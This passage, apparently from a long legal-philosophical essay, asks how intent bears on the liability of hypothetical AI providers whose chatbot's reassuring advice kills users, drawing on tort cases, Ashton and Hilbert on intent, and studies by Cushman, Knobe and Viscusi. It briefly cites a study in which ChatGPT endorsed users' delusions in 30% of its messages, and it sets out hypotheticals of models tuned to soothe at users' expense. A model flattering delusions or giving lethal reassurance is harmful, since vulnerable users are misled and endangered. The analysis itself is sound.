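American tort law has its own version of the rule, under which a person intends any result they know their act is substantially certain to cause. In the best-known case, *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that the boy had committed battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he didn't want to hurt or embarrass her.

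In that case there was one victim, a few feet away, and the harm followed in seconds. Courts have been less willing to apply the rule when many people might be harmed. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997), a truck driver who had shared a cab with a smoker for years sued the cigarette maker for battery. The federal court accepted that the company might have known smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, but dismissed the claim because the company did not know it would reach any particular non-smoker.

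In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), a couple complained that arsenic and cadmium from a smelter had settled on their land four miles away. The Washington Supreme Court found that the company had the intent needed for trespass, because it had known for decades that the particles it released must come down somewhere. The company could hardly have named the Bradleys either. The two cases seem to differ in geography, since a smelter's neighbours are a limited group who live in a known place.

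The commentary to the American Law Institute's third Restatement recommends limiting the test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. The commentary's reason is that otherwise a landowner who commissions a skyscraper would count as intending the injuries that builders predictably suffer, and a railway company would count as intending its accidents. The case for the test also weakens as the time between act and harm grows and the causal chain becomes more complicated.

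These limits very probably exclude the knowing provider. Its 100 million potential victims are spread across the country, the deaths occur over a year, and each death depends partly on a user's own decision to stay at home. So although the provider fits the Restatement's bare definition of intent, a court that followed the commentary would probably not treat the 800 deaths as intentional torts.

### Knowledge about a crowd

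The legal scholar Kenneth Simons defends limits of this kind in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualised knowledge that an act will harm a particular person from statistical knowledge that an activity will harm some number of people who can't yet be identified. Justice Kagan's fleeing driver, who sees the pedestrian in his path, has individualised knowledge. A contractor who expects three workers to die on a large project has only statistical knowledge, and may be blameless if the project is worthwhile and the site is as safe as reasonably possible. Simons thinks that knowingly concentrating a grave risk on one person is much harder to justify than spreading small risks over many, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

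Scale gives another reason to agree with him. Ashton points out that repetition can make at least one bad outcome very likely even if the chance on each occasion is tiny. Suppose a small provider makes the same change to its model for the same commercial reason, but has only 10,000 users. At 8 deaths per million users, the chance that anybody dies in a year is about 8%, so its managers are far from practically certain of a death. Ten thousand such companies would have 100 million users and cause about 800 deaths a year, without any of them knowing that it would kill someone. If statistical knowledge were intent, a single company with 100 million users would be killing intentionally, while the 10,000 small ones would be at most reckless, even though every user faced the same risk.

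But the number of people exposed to the risk can't be all that matters. Imagine a speculator who has bet against a drug company's shares. He slips one poisoned capsule into a batch that a million people will buy, and tips off a newspaper. He doesn't need anyone to die, because the scare will be enough to bring the share price down, but he is sure that somebody will take the capsule before the shops clear their shelves. Each buyer's risk is one in a million, lower than the risk to the knowing provider's users. Most people would still consider him much more like the plane bomber than like a carmaker.

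A defender of Simons can answer that the speculator took an outrageous risk for no good reason, and that we can condemn him as severely as we like without saying he knew he would kill anyone in particular. That is a fair answer, but it shifts attention from what the person knew to whether anything justified the risk, and there the knowing provider looks worse than the carmaker. A carmaker's forecast covers driving as a whole, which is useful to the people who bear the risk, and some deaths would remain after every reasonable precaution. The knowing provider's analysts calculated the effect of a single change that the company could reverse tomorrow, losing only some return visits.

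One could therefore replace the Restatement's limit with a different one: a company intends the deaths it is certain of if it could reasonably have avoided them. Under that rule, the knowing provider would intend the deaths and the careful carmaker would not. But "intent" would then depend on whether the company had a good excuse, which is already part of the definition of recklessness. It seems clearer to say that the knowing provider is like the reckless one, except that it is certain some users will die. Whatever a court calls their state of mind, the knowing managers deserve more blame because they couldn't tell themselves, as the reckless managers could, that perhaps nobody would die.

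### The Ford Pinto memo

The most famous case of a company that supposedly knew is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford began selling in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it. In 1977, the magazine Mother Jones attacked the car and printed a calculation from an internal Ford memo under the title *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover*.

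| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Changes to cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137 million |

According to its heading, the Ford memo concerns the "static rollover" part of a federal safety standard, which dealt with fuel leaking from vehicles that roll over. The complaint about the Pinto concerned collisions from behind. Many readers nonetheless concluded that Ford had let 180 Pinto owners burn to save $11 a car.

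The law professor Gary Schwartz explained this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by the whole American industry. Ford prepared the analysis for the federal regulator to argue against a proposed rule, and took the value of a life from the regulator's own figures. Schwartz also thought the usual death toll was far too high. Mother Jones had estimated at least 500 burn deaths, but the official count he relied on was 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after a rear collision. The older version persisted. A columnist at WardsAuto, a car-industry publication, repeated it while writing about Toyota's sudden-acceleration problems, before a Ford manager referred him to Schwartz's article.

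Even if the memo had been about the Pinto, it would have shown only statistical knowledge. It implies about 14 deaths per million vehicles, not far from the 8 per million users in our example, and Ford could not have said which vehicles would burn. The result also depended heavily on the value assigned to a life, and the calculation would have supported the change at about $690,000 per death instead of $200,000. Someone can think $200,000 was too low without thinking that the analysts wanted people to burn, and regulators do similar sums whenever they decide how strict a rule should be. If courts treated such calculations as proof of intent, companies would have a strong reason never to estimate deaths, and a careless provider would look better than one that had tried to measure the risk.

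Ford did know about safety problems specific to the Pinto. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, another car had hit a stalled Pinto from behind, killing the Pinto's driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger. The jury heard that prototypes had leaked fuel in crash tests at around 20 miles an hour, and that improvements costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank much safer. In 1978 it awarded the boy $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced sum in 1981, holding that "malice" under California law included conscious disregard of the probability that someone would be hurt. The award therefore did not require proof that Ford wanted anyone to burn or was certain that a particular person would.

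Prosecutors in Indiana also tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a Pinto in August 1978. Ford tried and failed to get the indictment dismissed, according to Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the case in 1980. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. By then the charge had narrowed to Ford's failure to warn owners or repair their cars in the 41 days before the crash, so the acquittal is little evidence of whether the original design was reckless. Neither case required proof that Ford intended the deaths.

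### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

Hal Ashton, a computer scientist, wanted definitions of intent precise enough to apply to software that chooses its own actions. He wrote them for the algorithm rather than its maker, but they refer only to an "agent", so they could also apply to a provider's managers.

An agent directly intends a result, on Ashton's definition, if four conditions hold when it acts:

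- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe the result or infer it;
- by its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result;
- it aims at the result, or had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause it.

An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. An agent also directly intends any intermediate result that its plan requires. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt an official. The knowing provider's plan requires soothing answers but not deaths, so it directly intends only the answers.

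The second half of the last condition, which Ashton calls "implicit aim", makes the definition too broad. He defends it with the example of someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head and can hardly deny aiming to harm them. But under this condition, a commuter who knows that driving could cause a crash, and that staying at home would be less likely to, directly intends any crash she has. The reckless and knowing providers would likewise directly intend their users' deaths, since both could have kept the old model. Ashton partly recognizes the problem, remarking that a self-driving car that followed such a rule too strictly might never leave the garage. Without implicit aim, his definition separates the deliberate provider from the others, as one would expect.

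In Ashton's account, an agent obliquely intends a side effect when it intends some other result and believes that the side effect is almost certain to follow either from the action or from the success of the plan. Success of the plan matters when, for example, the insurance fraudster's bomb has only a 30% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the bomb explodes as he wants, they will almost certainly die. Ashton concludes that the fraudster obliquely intends their deaths, even if the bomb turns out to be a dud.

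Ashton's definition is useful for thinking about tuning, which often fails. Suppose the knowing provider's engineers give the new reward a 30% chance of bringing users back more often, and its analysts are sure that if it does, about 800 people will die. The managers can't defend themselves by saying that the new reward probably wouldn't have worked, because they were counting on it to work and knew that people would die if it did. However, the definition isn't limited to cases where the potential victims belong to a small or local group, so a carmaker that is sure its cars will sell and that some buyers will die obliquely intends those deaths too.

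He also discusses an exception that the lawyer J. C. Smith proposed in 1990, under which a person doesn't obliquely intend a result that it is his purpose to avoid. For example, a father might throw his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall will cause terrible injuries but that the fire would kill the child. The exception doesn't help the knowing provider, which would prefer the deaths not to happen but isn't tuning the model to prevent them. It doesn't clearly help the well-meaning provider whose assistant saves 5,000 users and kills 800 either, because the father injures the same child he is trying to save, whereas this provider saves some people and kills others. Its managers are certain that the 800 will die, so on Ashton's definition they obliquely intend those deaths. They might still be right to release the model, which is a good reason not to equate "intended" with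 "unjustified". Defenders of double effect would avoid the problem by denying that foreseen deaths are intended.

An agent has ulterior intent, Ashton's third kind, if it has committed itself to an action should certain circumstances arise, and would intend the result by acting then. Suppose managers resolve in January to introduce the lethal reward if a rival overtakes them. They have ulterior intent from January, however unlikely they think the rival is to succeed. A model whose behaviour no longer changes after release is arguably committed in advance to everything it will do. Ashton notes that if such a model would commit a crime in some foreseeable situation, merely releasing it might count as a criminal attempt, which he warns could cause unexpected problems.

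### Hilbert's layers of intention

Some writers hold that an AI company's intentions are built into everything its model does. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that machine learning can't start until a person has chosen what the system should optimise, and that human decisions shape every later stage. He describes five layers:

- Layer 0 is the choice of objective, by investors and developers;
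- Layer 1 is training, in which the developer picks the data and shapes the model's behaviour;
- Layer 2 is deployment, in which a company chooses the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards;
- Layer 3 is use, in which someone types a particular request;
- Layer 4 is the continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it.

He concludes that courts can follow the chain of human decisions and divide responsibility among the people who made them, without asking whether a model has a mind. This works well against a company that blames its model as if it were a separate party. For example, a hospital algorithm overlooked sick Black patients because its designers had used past spending on care as a stand-in for medical need. Somebody chose that stand-in, and a court can ask what they knew about it.

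But the designers intended to predict spending. Hilbert says the bias did not come from malice, and he concedes that hardly anyone intends a model's harmful output. His layers don't distinguish between our five providers, because all five, including the careful one, deliberately chose an objective, training data and safeguards. The providers differ in how much they knew about the deaths that would follow. Hilbert also grades blame by knowledge, using the familiar scale from purpose to negligence, so his layers help identify who made the decisions but don't settle what those people intended.

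Hilbert illustrates the grading with dice. A company that makes a one-sided die acts with purpose, because it knows exactly how the die will land. A company that makes a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. If harm follows whenever the same number comes up five times in a row, Hilbert would call the maker reckless or negligent, depending on how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose odds the developer has set.

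The analogy leaves out scale, and scale is what makes the knowing provider a hard case. Hilbert puts the chance of the harmful run at 0.01%, which is about right for five rolls of one chosen number. The chance of five matching rolls of any number is about 0.08%. If 100 million customers each roll the die five times, about 77,000 of them will get such a run, and a maker that has done the calculation can be almost certain of this. The analogy also doesn't show why someone changed the odds. The deliberate and knowing providers load the die equally, but only the deliberate provider does it in order to make people die.

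Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that it is nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to one's end. That is true, but the 800 deaths are not a means to return visits. Anscombe's best-known example suggests that she did not mean the remark to cover known side effects. In *Intention* (1957), a man pumps water into a house, knows that someone has poisoned it, and says that he doesn't care about the poison and is only doing his job. She held that he pumps the water intentionally but does not intentionally supply poisoned water. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggest that many people would disagree with her. Whether or not she is right, the man's excuse is terrible, and the knowing provider's managers have the same one.

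Hilbert makes a stronger argument when he says that harm is often avoidable. He cites scores for emotional grooming and manipulation from KORA, a child safety benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, its later GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and GPT-5.4 fell back to 77%. He treats such differences as commercial choices. The rise suggests that better behaviour was possible, but the fall could have been either a choice or an unnoticed side effect of other training. If managers saw the lower score and released the model anyway, they knew it was less safe than the one before, whereas if nobody ran the test, they may only have been careless.

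### What OpenAI's 0.07% shows

OpenAI has published a figure that can look like the analysts' forecast in our example. In 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert applies the 0.07% rate to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. He argues that a company serving that many vulnerable people commercially takes on responsibility at the deployment layer, and that even a single case can matter more in law than a small percentage.

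The estimate shows that OpenAI knew it had a very large number of such users, so it could not plausibly claim that nobody had thought a person in a psychotic episode might consult the model. The estimate is also good evidence that the company ought to test how the model responds to delusions.

The figure doesn't show whether the model made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be 3 million people in a population of 900 million, without counting mania or other psychotic illnesses. Some of them would show signs of illness in conversation with any chatbot, however well it behaved. But the model could also be making thousands of people worse without pushing the total outside the normal range, just as 800 excess deaths would be hard to see among 800,000.

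Hilbert also cites a study of chat logs in which users endorsed delusions in 15% of their messages and ChatGPT did so in 30% of its own. This is closer to evidence of harm because it concerns what the model wrote. But it does not show what happened to those users afterwards, or whether they would have been better off without the model.

A provider would need a comparison to know that it was causing harm. It could introduce a change for a randomly chosen half of its users and watch both halves. If the share showing signs of psychosis rose from 0.07% to 0.08% only among those who got the change, giving it to all 900 million users would mean about 90,000 more people with such signs in a week. A provider that saw this result and went ahead would be a knowing provider for those episodes, though not yet for any deaths. A provider that took the danger seriously and could have run the comparison,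 but decided not to, would be closer to the reckless provider.

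## Do people judge deliberate harm more harshly than the same harm done by accident?

People judge deliberate harm much more harshly than the same harm done by accident. In the psychology study *Moral contamination*, participants rated how much they blamed someone who knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. The average rating was 6.64 if the person did it on purpose and 0.88 if it was an accident. In *When empathy leads to aggression* (2025), the average punishment rating was 54.5 for hurting someone deliberately and 21.4 for hurting someone by accident. Participants also wanted more punishment for deliberate aggression against an object (37.1) than for accidental harm to a person.

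These studies don't settle how people would compare our five providers. An accident may be nobody's fault, but the careless provider skipped a routine test. Someone who breaks a child's arm on purpose both wants the harm and expects it, so the studies can't show whether people would judge the deliberate provider differently from the knowing one.

### Belief, desire and outcome

In *Crime and punishment*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008) used stories that separate wanting to cause harm from expecting to cause it. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. The story has eight versions, which differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the metal burns the partner or the partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote the same eight versions for seven other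 settings. Volunteers on a website each rated eight stories on a seven-point scale, with 160 people making each type of judgement.

The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained. The rest came from interactions and error.

| Judgement | Belief that harm will follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
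| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered most for every judgement, but the percentages make its lead look larger than it is, because each factor's percentage rises with the square of its effect on the ratings. Belief affected wrongness ratings about 1.7 times as much as desire did, and punishment ratings only about 1.1 times as much.

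The careless provider is like Jenny when she neither wants nor expects the burn. The knowing provider is like Jenny when she expects the burn but doesn't want it, and the deliberate provider is like Jenny when she both wants and expects it. If people judged companies the same way, the blame they gave the knowing provider would be about two-thirds of the way from what they gave the careless provider to what they gave the deliberate one, but the punishment would be only about halfway. The comparison is rough because Jenny can hurt only one person, who is standing next to her, and because it is unclear from the story whether she should have known better when she expects no burn.

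In Cushman's experiments, whether harm occurred made almost no difference to how wrong people judged an act to be, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. So if a provider deliberately tuned a model to cause harm and failed, people would probably consider that nearly as wrong as if it had succeeded, but want a lighter punishment. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a recent review, still relies on these experiments for the claim that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what a person wanted and believed.

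In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal but then picks up a different hot piece and is burned by that. People blamed Jenny less in this version than when her partner escaped unhurt. Cushman's explanation is that people judge blame in two ways at once. They start with the harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start with the act and consider the person's state of mind. If the partner is burned, people trace the burn to the other piece of metal and clear Jenny. If there is no burn, they have no cause to look for, so they judge her mainly on her bad intention. Likewise, a provider that tried to tune a model to harm its users but failed might be blamed less if some of those users died of unrelated heart attacks.

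### The chairman who didn't care

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park directly whether a known side effect in a story was intentional. In the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Some participants instead read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

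Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about a benefit, 23% said he helped it intentionally.

Knobe then gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant. In one version, the lieutenant sends a squad up a hill into enemy fire, knowing that some of the soldiers will die and not caring, and 77% said that he put them in the line of fire intentionally. In the other version, the same order takes the soldiers out of danger, and 30% said that he did so intentionally. Knobe did not ask whether the lieutenant killed anyone intentionally, and some people might answer that question differently. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise on a scale from 0 to 6. Knobe suggested that people may call bad side effects intentional because they are more willing to blame than to praise.

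The chairman result is unusually solid. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 psychology findings with thousands of participants around the world, and only 15 held up. The typical effect shrank to a quarter of its original size, but Knobe's grew. Among 7,982 people, the average rating for whether the chairman acted intentionally was 5.34 out of 7 when he caused harm and 2.17 when he helped. One contrary result comes from Iran, where Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tried 16 new scenarios on 416 university students and did not find the effect. Only 26 students read each scenario, so this is weak evidence against Knobe. But *Many Labs 2* used only the chairman story, so it couldn't show how well the effect carries over to other scenarios.

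The knowing provider's managers are much like the chairman, but slightly better because they would be glad if nobody died. Some of the 82% may have been reacting to his indifference. Even so, a juror might well say the managers intended the 800 deaths, although their state of mind would count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code. Another problem is that courts look at intent to decide how much blame someone deserves, but if Knobe is right, jurors partly do the reverse and decide that an act was intentional because they already blame the person for it.

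### When intended damage seems larger

Intent can also affect how much damage people think was done. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske ran several experiments in which the harm was identical and only the intent differed. In one, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose employees lost pay, and those who learned that he had intended the loss thought it did more harm. In others, participants estimated the total damage from a water shortage and gave higher figures if somebody had caused it on purpose. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, report that participants exaggerated the harm even when they had an incentive to be accurate, and that a desire to blame someone accounted for the exaggeration.

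Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from judging deliberate harm more harshly. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and lay people all rated deliberate harms as more severe than comparable accidental ones. The judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than lay people did but rated deliberate harms about the same, so the gap was wider among the professionals. Some participants may have taken "how harmful" an action was to mean how bad it was, a misunderstanding that is less likely when people are asked for a sum of money.

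These findings suggest that a jury might award more for the deliberate provider's victims, even before considering punitive damages, although the families' losses are the same whichever provider caused the 800 deaths. Regulators could make a similar mistake. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism when the money would do more good against malnutrition. In our example, regulators might pursue a deliberate provider that kills 800 people instead of a careless one that kills 8,000.

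### Mock jurors and the company that did the sums

*Pricing lives for corporate risk decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises two experiments in which the economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to a company that weighs lives against costs, as Ford did in its notorious memo. The participants, 489 in one experiment and 206 in the other, were all eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that had chosen not to redesign an electrical system, although the change would have prevented ten expected deaths for $400 a car, or $40 million in all. The company had since fixed the design, and a court had already ordered it to pay $800,000 in compensation. Each participant read one version of the story and decided whether the company should also pay punitive damages.

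| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed costs against lives at $800,000 each, the court's figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Weighed costs against lives at $3 million each, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
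| Did an analysis, and explained how similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The median award more than tripled when the company had done the analysis, and nearly tripled again when the company had put a higher value on life. Viscusi suspects that jurors anchored on the company's figure. Those who wanted to make the company care more about safety may have felt they had to award more than the value it had already put on a life.

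The companies also differed in what they knew. The one without an analysis thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one, whereas the others had estimated how many people would die. If knowing about deaths makes causing them worse, jurors had a reason to punish those companies more. But knowledge doesn't explain the rise from $3.5 million to $10 million, or the fall back to $1 million when the company explained what its analyses had achieved.

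Viscusi argued in an earlier article, *Corporate risk analysis*, that liability should depend on the safety decision a company made and not on whether it analysed the risk first. Otherwise, testing for harm can raise a company's penalty. Suppose a provider is deciding whether to study how its new tuning affects users' health. If the study finds a fault that is cheap to correct, the provider can correct it and is better off for having looked. If the correction is expensive and the provider releases the model anyway, the study becomes the best evidence against it. Without a study, the provider can say it thought the risk was small. On Viscusi's medians, it could pay $10 million with the study and $1 million without it. Avoiding the study for this reason would be wilful ignorance, but the families would have to prove that this was the reason.

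General Motors seems to have discouraged its staff from writing about danger. A company memo listed words to avoid, including "defect", "safety" and "deathtrap". Company officials classed a faulty ignition switch that killed at least 13 people as a matter of "convenience". Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits probably helped create this culture, though he concedes that nobody has established the link.

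He would stop plaintiffs from using an analysis against a company if the company follows federal procedures, uses the government's value of a life (then $9.1 million), and finds that the safety measure costs more than it is worth. The knowing provider would probably not qualify, because 800 lives at $9.1 million each come to about $7.3 billion a year, or $73 per user, and the company could save those lives by giving up some return visits.

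### Were the mock jurors wrong?

Viscusi regards many of these awards as mistakes. In another experiment, an airline declined to spend $2,000 to repair a cargo door when the expected cost of an accident was $1,500. In one version, this figure came from a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that would kill 290 people and cost $1.5 billion. By Viscusi's standard the airline wasn't even negligent, but 84% of participants across the versions wanted punitive damages.

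The law professor Neal Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, replied that these jurors may have had different values. Someone can reasonably think that a company should take a cheap precaution against killing people even if it costs slightly more than the expected harm. About 30% of the roughly 90 judges who considered the same stories also chose punitive damages, and 69% did so in the version with 290 deaths, which is hard to attribute entirely to ignorance of the law. Feigenson also notes that ExxonMobil partly funded the research programme, though he judges the studies on their merits. The carmaker's redesign would have cost $4 million per life saved, which was above the regulator's value of $3 million per life but well below the later value of $9.1 million.

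An experiment can show that people's judgements are mistaken only if there is a correct answer to compare them with. Ames and Fiske had one, the total of a list of damages, but there is no correct answer to how much a company should spend to save a life. Viscusi's results therefore help predict how jurors will react to a provider's internal forecast of deaths, but they don't show that those reactions are wrong. Experiments can't settle the philosophical disputes either. Cushman's volunteers thought that desire affects whether an act is permissible, but Judith Jarvis Thomson already believed that people are confused about this.

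Even as predictions of what real juries would do, the percentages may not be accurate. Viscusi's participants answered alone after reading a short summary, and real juries award punitive damages far less often. But experiments that Feigenson reviews found that group deliberation makes awards larger.

### What voters want from AI companies

The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports the magazine's 2025 poll of American voters, in which 79% thought companies should "definitely" or "probably" be liable if following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. Answers varied little with race, sex, income, education or presidential vote.

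That question didn't mention fault. If we take their answers literally, the 79% want all five providers to pay, including the careful one for its 800 deaths. But 75% also said that chatbots giving medical advice should meet the same legal standards as licensed professionals, and a doctor who took reasonable care doesn't normally owe damages when a patient dies. If both questions went to the same people, at least 54% agreed with both statements. Perhaps they assumed that a chatbot gives harmful advice only when its maker has been careless, or perhaps they never considered a careful provider.

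The Argument favours letting people sue AI companies but doesn't endorse everything the voters asked for. It warns that if companies were liable for any medical advice, they would work hard to stop their models from giving it, including advice to go to the emergency room now.

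## What does intent change in a claim for damages?

A man with chest pain asks an AI assistant on a Saturday whether he should go to hospital. It tells him the pain can probably wait until Monday, and he dies on Sunday night. His wife and children sue the provider. Suppose their loss comes to $2 million and they can prove he would have lived if the model had told him to go to hospital, which would be very difficult in practice. The $2 million is the same whichever of the five providers built the model, because compensation measures what the family lost. But the provider's state of mind can affect whether the family wins, whether they collect the full $2 million, and whether a court awards more than that.

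### Negligence and the Hand formula

The family's most obvious claim is negligence, for which the family must show that the provider took less care than it should have. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the bargeman was away, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. Under Hand's formula, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

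To apply the formula to our example, we need a value for L. The US Department of Transportation valued each prevented death at $13.7 million in 2024 prices when evaluating safety measures. This "value of a statistical life" comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. It is much larger than the family's $2 million because it includes what the man's life was worth to him. At that value, 800 deaths a year amount to about $11 billion, or $110 per user.

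The careless provider didn't know that its model had a lethal fault, so it would be unfair to set P at 1. Suppose that only one new model in a thousand has a fault this serious. Releasing a model untested then carries an expected loss of about $11 million a year (a thousandth of $11 billion). Testing the model with the medical questions takes an afternoon, and the provider has to pay for a correction only if it finds a fault. Even if the testing and any correction cost $100,000, the expected loss would be about 100 times as large, so the provider was negligent.

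An engineer had warned the reckless provider, and that warning raises P. If it implied a 10% chance of a lethal fault, the expected loss was $1.1 billion, which is more than any plausible study of the danger would cost.

The knowing provider's analysts are sure of the 800 deaths, so P is practically 1, and the burden of avoiding them is the value of the return visits. If those visits are worth $200 million a year, the provider is plainly negligent. But if they were worth $12 billion, the provider would not be negligent under the formula, even though its managers knew that 800 people would die. A court might refuse to count revenue from soothing sick people as a benefit, but the formula has no term for what anyone knew or wanted, though knowledge can change P.

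The deliberate provider could have avoided all 800 deaths at no cost by leaving its model alone. Even if its owners' pension business would have lost money as a result, that wouldn't help the provider's defence, because no court would accept the profit from killing someone as a justification.

Only the careful provider avoids liability. The negligence claim against it fails because it took every precaution known at the time, so the family can't point to another it should have taken.

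Judges rarely ask jurors to do this arithmetic. They usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done, and jurors can dislike a company because it did the calculation. The formula still helps explain why the deliberate and the careless provider both lose, since B is tiny compared with P × L in both cases.

### Defective design

The family could also sue under product liability, if the court accepts that the model is a product. American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, usually by comparison with a safer design the maker could have used. California lets an injured person win under either test, following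 *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Both tests apply to the product, not the people who made it. An ordinary user probably expects a health assistant to recognise that chest pain can be an emergency, so all five models may fail the consumer-expectation test. But California courts reserve that test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. A judge might decide that a language model is too complicated for that test and have the jury apply the risk-utility test instead.

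Under the risk-utility test, the deliberate provider loses easily. The only feature in dispute is the tendency to delay treatment, which has no benefit to weigh against 800 deaths, and the safer alternative is the model as it was before the tuning. The careless provider loses almost as easily because a small correction would have removed the fault without making the model less useful. The knowing and reckless providers can at least argue that some users like a soothing assistant and come back for that reason. That argument is weak when the same trait kills people, and a jury could also ask why the provider couldn't have kept the soothing manner for every subject except chest pain.

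A careful provider's liability depends on the state's law. The American Law Institute's third Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, so a provider has a good defence if no known test would have caught the model's flaw. In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court allowed jurors to judge a design with hindsight, which is worse for a careful provider.

Intention does matter in one area of product liability. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the maker is then liable even if it took all possible care. The family could argue that the careful provider's model departed from its design, since nobody there wanted it to reassure people having heart attacks. The provider would answer that every copy of the model behaves the same way, which usually indicates a design problem. Oddly, the family could not use this argument against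 the deliberate provider, because its model works as its managers intended.

### What intent adds to the claim

Four of the five providers therefore owe compensation for negligence, and all five may owe it for a defective design. If the family can also prove that the provider meant to harm users, the family can bring some further claims and faces fewer obstacles.

Battery, the best-known intentional tort, requires a harmful or offensive contact. The contact can be indirect, as when someone poisons a drink, but the deliberate provider's model only wrote sentences and the man died of a blocked artery, so a court might well find no contact. The third Restatement has a broader rule that fits better, making anyone who intentionally causes physical harm liable for it. Fraud also fits better, since the provider arranged for the model to give the man false reassurance and he relied on it. The knowing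 provider will probably avoid these intentional-harm claims, because the commentary to the Restatement would confine "substantial certainty" to known or local victims.

Intent also widens liability for unlikely consequences. A negligent company generally pays only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless. Suppose the man survives with a weakened heart, collapses on the stairs three months later, and breaks his son's back by falling on him. A court might consider the son's injury too remote from a skipped test. It would be more willing to hold a deliberate provider liable, because under the third Restatement people who cause harm intentionally or recklessly are liable for a wider range of harms. The rule makes no difference to a death from delayed treatment, because that is the danger the test would have revealed.

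The man's own conduct matters more. Jurors might assign him 30% of the fault for consulting a chatbot about his chest pain instead of calling an ambulance. In most states, the careless provider would then owe $1.4 million instead of $2 million. Many courts don't make this reduction when the defendant acted intentionally, so the deliberate provider would owe the full amount. A few states, such as Virginia and Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault on the man's part could defeat the claim against the careless provider. That rule never protected people who caused harm on purpose, so in those states the family's choice of claim could decide whether they recover the $2 million or nothing.

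Intent can also affect whether the terms of service protect a provider. Companies often ask users to agree not to sue, or to accept no more than a small sum. States differ on whether such a term can defeat a claim for a death caused by carelessness, but California's Civil Code voids it as a defence to fraud or wilful injury.

Intent can occasionally harm the family's case. New York, for example, gives an injured person three years to sue for negligence but only one for battery.

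### Punitive damages

Intent makes the largest difference in punitive damages. Ordinary carelessness does not justify them, so the careless provider would owe only compensation. The deliberate provider could clearly owe punitive damages, and so could the knowing and reckless ones, because most states allow punishment for a conscious disregard of people's safety. In California, the family must prove "malice, oppression, or fraud" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensation. Malice there can be an intention to injure or, as in the Pinto case, a conscious disregard of other people's safety. The family must also connect this state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent of the company.

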